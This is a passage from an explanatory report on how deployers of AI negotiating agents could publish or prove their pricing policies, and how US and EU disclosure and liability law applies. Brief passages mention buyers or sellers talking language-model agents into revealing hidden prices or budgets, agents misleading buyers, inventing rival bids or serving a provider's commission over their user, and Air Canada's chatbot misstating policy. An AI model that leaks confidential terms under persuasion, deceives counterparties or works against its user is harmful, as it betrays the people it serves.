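| Filing with a regulator | The regulator | Nothing | The regulator may leak the policy or never study it |
| Escrow | The escrow agent | Nothing until the agent releases it | The agent may leak it |
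| Hash opened later | Nobody else | Whether the policy changed, once the deployer reveals it | The deployer may refuse to reveal it |
| Commitment with proofs | Nobody else | The proven properties, and whether the outcome follows from the policy | The proofs may cover the wrong properties |

Filing a policy doesn't show that the deployer uses it. Kroll and colleagues point to US voting machines, whose software often needs official certification. In many cases, the machines ran newer, uncertified versions because of pressure to fix errors or add features.

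A deployer could solve this problem by filing its policy with a regulator and giving customers proofs about their own deals. It would publish a commitment to the policy and give the regulator the key that shows the two match. The regulator would judge the policy, and customers would use the proofs to check that their deals followed from the approved version. An escrow agent could also hold a copy in case the deployer went out of business or refused to cooperate with a court, though each additional copy makes a leak more likely.

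Researchers have designed similar systems for governments. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, judges, police and companies publish commitments to their actions under secret surveillance orders and prove that those actions are consistent. They can also calculate totals for the public without revealing individual cases. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* extends the idea to secret rules, so the public can check that officials obeyed a rule without knowing what it was. Such a system can expose disobedience, but it gives the public no way to object to the rule, just as customers can't object to a seller's policy if they can't read it.

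### Choosing what to prove

A proof that a pricing rule is incentive compatible is little evidence that the deal is good for the buyer, since a fixed price of 99 is as incentive compatible as one of 45. Buyers may care more about whether the price can exceed 90 or whether the rule uses health data. Canetti and colleagues' method can cover any such property that the seller can state precisely and prove. But a seller that chooses which properties to prove will prefer ones that make it look good, so the choice is better made by law or by a trading platform.

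Some proofs would harm customers. If a seller proved that its hidden rule matches every price cut, the proof would discourage rivals from cutting prices, even though they hadn't read the rule. A seller could instead prove that its rule doesn't use rivals' prices.

Hidden rules also make it harder to compare sellers. Two sellers might both prove that their rules are incentive compatible even though one charges 70 and the other 50. A buyer who reported a value of 80 to both might have to buy from both. Canetti and colleagues say that cryptography could help a buyer choose between hidden offers, but they leave the details to others.

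The method can also give the seller an advantage in later deals. A buyer who reports 60 and is refused has told the seller what the good is worth to them, but has learned only that the price is above 60. The seller could return the next week with a hidden price of 59. A buyer who expected this would report less than 60 the first time, so buyers have an incentive to be truthful in a single deal but may not in a long relationship. Vieweg had some reason to offer less, since a high offer could have raised Goethe's next price, but that reason was weak because Goethe kept changing publishers.

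The 2023 version of Canetti and colleagues' paper describes a way to hide the buyer's report as well. Both sides use secure multiparty computation, which lets them calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. This usually takes much more computation. It also gives participants new ways to threaten each other, and a large enough group of them could corrupt the result.

Secrecy can also help both sides. Canetti and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Jernej Čopič and Clara Ponsatí in which bargaining through a mediator who hides the offers can increase the parties' combined gain. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Pablo Guillen and Rustamdjan Hakimov on a procedure for matching people to places. More participants answered truthfully when they were told only that honesty was the best strategy than when they were also told how the procedure worked. Participants given only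 the advice had to take it on trust. A proof would give customers a better reason to believe a seller, but only if they came to trust such proofs as they trust the lock symbol in a web browser.

### What outcomes reveal over time

The proofs reveal only the stated properties and the outcomes, but buyers can learn a great deal about the policy from the outcomes. In the hidden-price example, the first buyer to pay 70 learns the whole rule and can tell everyone else. Even without a sale, buyers who had reported 60, 65 and 69 could share their results and conclude that the price was at least 70.

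More complicated rules stay hidden for longer. Suppose the seller has two products and the buyer wants only one. The buyer values the first at 80 and the second at 60, and buys the first for 70, gaining 10. The buyer can infer that the second costs at least 50, because at a lower price it would have been the better purchase, but doesn't learn its exact price.

Canetti and colleagues also show how to hide a price after a sale by making the payment random. Instead of charging 70, the seller could charge 100 with 70% probability and nothing otherwise, and prove that the draw was fair. The buyer would see only a payment of 100 or 0. But buyers who pooled the results of 100 purchases could usually estimate the price to within about 9, and with 2,000 purchases to within about 2. Many people who value a good at 75 would also dislike a 70% chance of paying 100 for it.

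A single outcome is sometimes enough to reveal a secret policy. The 2023 paper considers an organiser who secretly gives some participants' benefits more weight than others' when choosing an outcome, and sets payments that give participants a reason to report honestly. Except in trivial cases, anyone who knows all the participants' reports can work out every weight from one result.

### Short rules and language models

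The method suits policies that fit in a short program, such as a concession schedule or a price formula, because the seller can prove each outcome with modest computing power.

A promise such as "the agent never misleads a buyer" is much harder to handle, because nobody has a precise formula for what counts as misleading. Canetti and colleagues argue that a designer who knows their rules have a property should be able to prove it, but someone who deploys a language model usually has only test results.

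Kroll and colleagues see a similar difficulty with any rule that a computer learns from data. Nobody can verify such a rule directly, because no programmer wrote it. They suggest deciding which properties the system must have and designing the training to guarantee them. Researchers have done this for some mathematical definitions of fairness, but honesty in conversation is harder to define.

A deployer could therefore let a short program apply the secret pricing rule and use the language model only to write the messages. The program should withhold the price from the model until it is time to reveal it. Otherwise a buyer might talk the model into disclosing the price. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, sellers talked shopping agents into disclosing their budgets.

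## What the law requires firms to disclose and how it treats departures

US and EU law require firms to disclose parts of the rules they use to set prices, rank offers or match orders. Most of these duties cover far less than a whole response policy. The table orders them by how much of the rule they reveal, and it includes a proposal by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

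| Duty | What the firm discloses | What a reader still can't predict |
|---|---|---|
| New York's pricing notice | That an algorithm used the customer's personal data | Whether the data raised or lowered the price |
| FTC proposal | The basis for the price and the types of data behind it | By how much each item changes the price |
| EU ranking rules | The main factors and why some count more than others | Where a particular offer will appear |
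| EU data protection law | How one person's data led to one result | How the firm would treat other people |
| Form ATS-N for US stock trading venues | Order types, matching rules and differences in treatment | Other traders' orders and the details of the code |

### A notice beside the price

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025. A business that uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set a price must usually display this sentence near the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. Insurers and many financial firms are exempt. Ride-sharing apps are also exempt if they use a passenger's location only to calculate the fare from the trip's distance and time.

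The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued to block the law, arguing that the sentence would make shoppers suspicious of prices that were often discounts. US courts allow states to make businesses disclose plain facts about what they sell if the duty is not too burdensome. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025 because the sentence was factual and accurate.

The federation was right that a seller would print the same sentence whether its pricing helps or harms buyers. Suppose the seller whose good costs 40 has data that reveal only whether a buyer values the good above or below 70. Its most profitable prices are 70 for the higher group, as before, and 55 for the lower group. Nobody pays more than under the single price, and buyers' average gain rises from 4.5 to about 5.6. But if the data reveal every buyer's exact value, the seller can charge each buyer that value,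 and buyers gain nothing.

Since 2022, EU law has required a similar notice when a firm personalises a price by automated decision-making. Such notices cost almost nothing to print, so a firm unsure whether the law applies may print one beside every price. Shoppers would then be unable to tell which prices were personalised.

Free-speech law limits how broadly US states can require notices. In November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users that AI answers may be inaccurate. She objected that the bill would also have covered artistic content that nobody expects to be factual (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). A law requiring firms to publish how an agent sets prices would be easier to defend, because it would cover only commercial facts.

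### The basis of a personalised price

The FTC wants firms to disclose more than their use of an algorithm. *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), issued on 19 August, covers markets such as groceries, where people expect everyone to see the same price. A firm that personalises prices there should disclose that it does so, on what basis, and from what types of data. Telling a customer only that a price was "specially selected" would probably mislead. It would probably be enough to disclose that the price reflects the customer's estimated willingness to pay, based on earlier purchases from the same shop through the same account.

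The FTC relies on a law against deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their decision. The FTC reasons that a shopper who sees an ordinary price assumes others would pay the same, so a firm that doesn't disclose personalised pricing misleads them. The omission affects the decision because a shopper who knew might browse privately, choose a shop with uniform prices or decide not to buy.

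A firm can also deceive customers by misstating the basis for a price. In one of the FTC's examples, customers believe a price is a discount for their loyalty, when it is a higher price based on their disposable income or their shopping elsewhere. A seller that published a pricing policy and then used other data to set prices would be in much the same position.

A practice is unfair, even if it creates no false impression, when it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Here the harm is the higher price. Customers who don't know which data raised it can't correct mistakes in the data or change the behaviour it records. The FTC adds that a firm could achieve any benefits of personalised pricing without hiding it. It compares the proposal with existing credit law, under which a lender that charges more because of a credit report must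 tell the borrower, who can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

The same reasoning supports publishing a policy before a sale, since customers can avoid a higher price only if they learn what causes it before they buy. But a firm could follow the FTC's proposal without disclosing how much any piece of data adds to the price, or how its agent responds to a counter-offer. The FTC takes no position on whether personalised pricing can be unfair when the firm discloses it fully.

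The statement was still a proposal on 5 October 2026, when the law firm Wiley discussed it in *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity and Cities Join States*. Even a final version would not bind the FTC or firms, and the FTC would have to prove in each case that a firm had broken existing law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that the agency already has investigations under way. On 28 October it ordered nine large companies, including airlines, ride-sharing firms and food-delivery firms, to supply information for a study of personalised pricing, according to an FTC press release (2026).

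### Ranking factors and "the logic involved"

A 2019 EU regulation requires online marketplaces and search engines to describe the main factors that determine how they rank businesses, and why some count more than others. If a business can pay for a better position, the platform must explain how payment affects the ranking. The platform doesn't have to disclose its algorithm, or any information that would clearly let people manipulate the results in ways that harm consumers. Platforms can therefore do what credit bureaus do and publish the factors without their exact weights. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation because much of it overlaps with newer laws. One of these, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations.

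EU data protection law requires more detail when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone. That person has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because the firm's automated assessment rated them a poor credit risk. The firm had declined to explain the assessment fully, citing trade secrecy.

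The court ruled that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not meet this requirement. The firm might meet it by explaining how different data would have changed the result. For example, a seller could tell a buyer, "You paid 70, but a year of prompt payments would have brought the price down to 65."

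A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must still give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This resembles the arrangement in which a deployer files its policy with a regulator and customers see only the parts that concern them.

The requirement to explain what the firm actually did matters for AI agents because an agent may not follow its published policy. Suppose a seller's policy promises a discount for prompt payment, but its language model overlooks the customer's payment record. If the seller quoted only the policy, it would be explaining a calculation that never took place. The seller would have to find out what its agent did, which requires good logs.

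The right has limited use in bargaining. It protects individuals, so a supplier company negotiating with Walmart's agent can't invoke it. Most shop prices probably don't affect anyone seriously enough to trigger the right, although European data protection authorities have written that a price high enough to shut someone out of a service could qualify. Firms must also give some information about the logic when they collect the data, but the dispute over a detailed explanation in the Austrian case arose only after the refusal.

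### Dark pools that broke their own rules

Stock trading offers the most complete legal model for a published response policy. A dark pool is a private trading venue that doesn't show orders before it matches them. Investors use dark pools to sell large holdings without alerting the rest of the market, so they need to trust the operator with information that others could exploit. For years, US operators described their matching rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in confidential filings, and customers relied largely on what the operators chose to tell them.

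Several operators ran their trading venues differently from how they had described them to customers. Barclays sorted traders by how aggressively they traded and let customers avoid the aggressive ones. But it overrode the sorting for some traders, so customers still traded with aggressive traders they had blocked. In January 2016 Barclays admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $35 million each to the SEC and New York State.

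Credit Suisse settled similar charges on the same day for $84.3 million, without admitting them. It had told customers that it sorted traders objectively and transparently, but the SEC said the sorting was not transparent and depended heavily on subjective judgements. UBS had settled a year earlier for $14.4 million. The SEC found that UBS had offered a special kind of order almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency traders, who could use it to get ahead of other customers by bidding a fraction of a cent more.

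A firm can be liable even if nobody intended to mislead. Deutsche Bank told clients that its software ranked dark pools by the quality of their trading and sent orders accordingly. An undetected coding error inflated the ranks of at least two pools, which then received millions of orders that should have gone elsewhere. The bank agreed in December 2016 to pay $37 million to the SEC and New York State. The SEC relied on a law that covers negligent misstatements about securities as well as deliberate ones. A deployer would make a comparable mistake if it let a model update change its agent's conduct and left the old policy online.

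### What Form ATS-N covers

In 2018 the SEC adopted Form ATS-N, a public filing for dark pools and similar venues that trade US-listed stocks. Operators must state:

- which types of order the venue accepts, and how it prices and prioritises matches;
- whether the operator or its affiliates trade there, and who can see customers' orders;
- how the venue sorts traders into groups, and whether customers can avoid particular groups;
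- whether any customers get different services or fees.

An operator must file notice of a material change at least 30 days before making it, and must promptly correct any mistakes it finds. The SEC can block a venue whose form is seriously deficient, but it doesn't endorse the rules or guarantee that the form is accurate.

A trader who reads the form can learn most of what determines how the venue will respond to an order, but can't predict the outcome exactly because it also depends on other people's orders. Operators don't have to publish their source code, so the program could differ from the form's description.

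The form suits dark pools partly because its readers are professionals who trade there repeatedly and can move their orders elsewhere. Dark pools also run on ordinary code, so an inspector can compare the program with its description on the form. A similar form for negotiating agents could require each deployer to disclose whether code enforces its price limits, which customer data its agent uses, and whether some customers get a different model or prompt.

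### The request to publish Google's auction code

In its case against Google's advertising business, the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google publish code, not just descriptions. Google runs an exchange called AdX, where advertisers bid for space on websites, and a program called DFP, which websites use to decide which advertisement fills each space. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for both and unlawfully tied them together.

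Google had used the auction rules to favour AdX. A practice called "first look" let AdX buy an ad space before other exchanges could bid. Another, "last look", let it bid after learning the best competing offer, according to a lawsuit by its rival Index Exchange that PPC Land (2026) describes. A competitor that didn't know how DFP chose the winner would have found such favouritism hard to prove.

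The US Department of Justice asked the court to make Google sell AdX within 12 months and publish DFP's final auction logic under a neutral administrator. Google would later have to sell the rest of DFP if competition did not return. According to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026), a software expert estimated that open-sourcing the logic alone would take 24 months. Google's documents showed that it had studied the option internally.

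Google instead offered to give rival programs AdX's bids in real time, to treat those programs equally in speed and data, and never to bring back first look or last look. The bid data would show rivals what AdX had offered for a particular ad space. The code would also have shown how DFP would choose among bids not yet made, including how it would break a tie between AdX and a rival.

On 2 September 2026, Judge Brinkema rejected both proposed sales and the open-sourcing of the auction logic, but accepted most of the proposed rules for Google's conduct. The court unsealed the opinion two weeks later. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, reports that Brinkema thought a break-up too complex and expected data sharing and compatibility with rival products to serve the same purpose. Brinkema also noted that the plaintiffs had not found a buyer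 for AdX and that AI might disrupt the market anyway. Montoya focuses on the sales and gives no separate reason why Brinkema rejected open-sourcing.

Montoya objects that Google had repeatedly replaced one abusive tactic with another. That history supports access to the auction rules as well as a break-up, because a ban on last look does not prevent a new practice with the same effect. But Google's competitors would also have read the code, and bidders might have found a standard public rule easier to game. The Department of Justice (2026) presented the outcome as substantial relief because Google must integrate its products closely with those of its rivals.

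Someone may still inspect the auction on the court's behalf. The department had asked for an independent trustee with full access to the source code for six years, and the opinion provides for a monitor and a technical committee. The two sides filed a draft judgment on 2 October that left deadlines, access to data and the monitor's powers in dispute. Brinkema had not signed it by 6 October (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). A monitor who can read the code could detect a new form of favouritism without showing the auction rules to every bidder.

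### Disclose it or ban it

Some legislators would rather ban personalised pricing than have firms disclose it. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey already have bans, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026). Seattle adopted a ban in October 2026 that applies from September 2027 to grocers with at least 20 shops worldwide.

New York City's council passed a broader ban on surveillance pricing by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November. It covers most industries, online and in shops, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. In *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, the privacy group EPIC urged Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who supports the ban, to sign it. A similar statewide bill passed in June, but Governor Hochul had not signed it by mid-November.

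Supporters argue that a notice doesn't solve the customer's problem, because someone who learns that a medicine's price depends on their data may still need the medicine and have no other shop nearby. According to Wiley, Sam Levine, who heads the city's consumer protection department, contends that New York's disclosure law and federal enforcement don't adequately address the harm. Consumer groups made a related point to the FTC about its proposed statement, as the title of Truth in Advertising's *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026) indicates.

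Opponents fear that bans will reduce discounts. Uber, whose delivery service lets restaurants offer discounts based on customers' searches and earlier orders, said that New York City's ban would make it harder for small restaurants to compete with national chains. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, replied that the ban would not affect discounts (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). The bill exempts "bona fide" discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent.

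That exemption will be hard to police. A seller could raise its list price from 70 to 100 and use personal data to offer most customers a "discount" down to the most they would pay. To tell a real discount from a disguised surcharge, an inspector would need to know the seller's pricing rule, or at least what most customers pay. Enforcing a ban may therefore require disclosure to a regulator, even if customers never see the rule.

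The economic evidence doesn't settle the dispute. In a study published in 2023, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalised prices with business customers of the recruitment site ZipRecruiter and estimated that personalisation raised profits by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers as a group lost, but more than 60% got a lower price. The FTC also cites a 2024 study by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, which found that consumers can be worse off when only some firms can personalise prices than when all or none can. A city-wide ban at least avoids that situation among local shops.

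Nobody knows how common the practice is. Smalley reports widespread suspicion but limited public evidence. New York's council cited a whistleblower who said a ride-sharing app charged more when a customer's phone battery was low. In another case, the price of a television in Target's app changed by $100 depending on whether the shopper was inside the store or in the car park. Disclosure could supply the missing evidence, so even legislators who may later choose a ban have a reason to require it.

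### Whether anyone uses the notices

Shoppers are unlikely to study an agent's concession schedule, since they rarely read long terms. In a 2014 study, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visits to the websites of 90 software sellers. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those spent too little time on it to read more than a small part.

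A short notice beside the price is easier to see, but it may not change what people do. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested notices about personalised pricing in laboratory experiments in Ireland and Chile and published the results in 2021. Many participants did not notice or understand the notices, which had no significant effect on their purchases. People might care more about their own rent or air fare than about choices in an experiment, but the result is still a reason not to rely on the sentence New York requires to restrain sellers.

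Customers who do read the terms can sometimes protect those who don't. In 1979 Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued that sellers may improve their terms for everyone in order to keep the minority who compare. Suppose the seller earns 30 on each sale, and a clause in its policy brings in another 5 from each customer who hasn't read it. Customers who read the clause go elsewhere. If a share *x* of customers read it, the clause pays only if

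35(1 − *x*) > 30

so only if *x* is below one seventh, or about 14%. At one or two readers in 1,000, the seller loses almost nothing by keeping the clause.

Buyers' agents could change this. If 20% of customers used an agent that read every policy and avoided the clause, the seller would do better to drop the clause for everyone. Such an agent could also respond to a notice in ways most people wouldn't bother to, such as requesting the price again without logging in.

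The sentence New York requires firms to display doesn't identify the data behind a price, so an agent could only guess which information to withhold. Under the FTC's proposal, the firm would have to disclose that earlier purchases affected the price, and the agent could then check whether a new account got a better one. A law written for agents would require the disclosures in a standard format that software can read.

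The protection may not reach people without agents. Schwartz and Wilde's argument works only if the seller can't tell careful customers from the rest. Software often identifies itself or behaves in recognisable ways, so a seller could drop the clause for agents and keep it for humans. The seller could also block agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop Perplexity's shopping agent from buying on Amazon for users. An agent may also work against its user, such as when its provider earns a commission from certain sellers. This is one reason Genasci Smith and colleagues want a duty of loyalty.

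No field study has shown how buyers' agents change sellers' terms. In tests, some shopping agents exceeded their budgets or revealed them, which suggests that a buyer's agent needs to stay within its budget and keep it private, as well as read a policy well.

### Liability for a published policy

A firm that publishes a policy makes a representation to its customers, and departing from it can be deceptive even if no law required the policy. The FTC has long applied this principle to privacy policies and other descriptions of how software behaves. Snapchat, for example, settled with the FTC in 2014 over its claim that messages would disappear, when recipients could save them in several ways. A seller that publishes "our agent never invents a rival bid" would face the same kind of claim if its agent invented one.

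The penalty for a first offence may be small. The FTC usually can't fine a firm for a deceptive act unless an earlier order or a specific rule already forbids it, so it typically obtains an order first and seeks fines for later breaches. For example, Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged breaches of a 2012 privacy order. Customers may also be able to sue under state consumer law, or under contract law if the policy was part of their deal.

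A firm can also be liable when its agent misstates a correctly published policy. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The policy on another page of the airline's website did not allow this. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him for negligent misrepresentation. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website over another.

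The ruling is the opposite of the rule for filed railway tariffs, where the published rate overrode whatever an employee had promised. For AI agents, the Canadian approach is fairer to customers because the deployer chose the agent and can test it. But it makes a published policy a weaker commitment to hold firm. If the seller's policy fixes the price at 70 and a buyer talks the agent into 60, the seller may have to honour the lower price. The seller could reduce this risk by making any price below 70 invalid until a separate program confirms it, and by telling buyers so before they negotiate.

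Strict liability for every departure would discourage clear promises. Suppose a law fined deployers up to $1,000 each time an agent broke its published policy, as New York can for a missing notice. A deployer whose agent made a mistake in 1% of 10,000 negotiations would owe up to $100,000. A firm could avoid the fines by publishing nothing, or make violations hard to prove by publishing only "we aim to treat customers fairly."

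Courts sometimes protect firms that make vague statements. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a US health insurer had described its commitment to integrity and its policies for following the law, and investors sued after regulators found serious failures. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the statements were too general for investors to rely on. A customer would have a much stronger case over a precise promise about the maximum price than over a general promise of fairness, so a cautious lawyer would advise the firm to publish only the general promise.

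Requiring every firm to answer the same specific questions, as Form ATS-N does, gives them less to gain from being vague. A dark pool has to say who sees customers' orders and can't answer with general claims about its integrity. Regulators could also treat honest mistakes less severely if the deployer reports them, corrects them quickly and repays the customers affected, while keeping large penalties for hidden instructions and repeated errors in the deployer's favour.

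A deployer can also limit its liability by promising only what it can control. If code enforces a price limit, the deployer could promise a refund to anyone who pays more. Instead of promising that the agent will be honest, it could publish a dated test result for a named model version, such as "the agent misled the buyer in 4 of 300 test negotiations". That statement would remain true even if the agent later misled another buyer.
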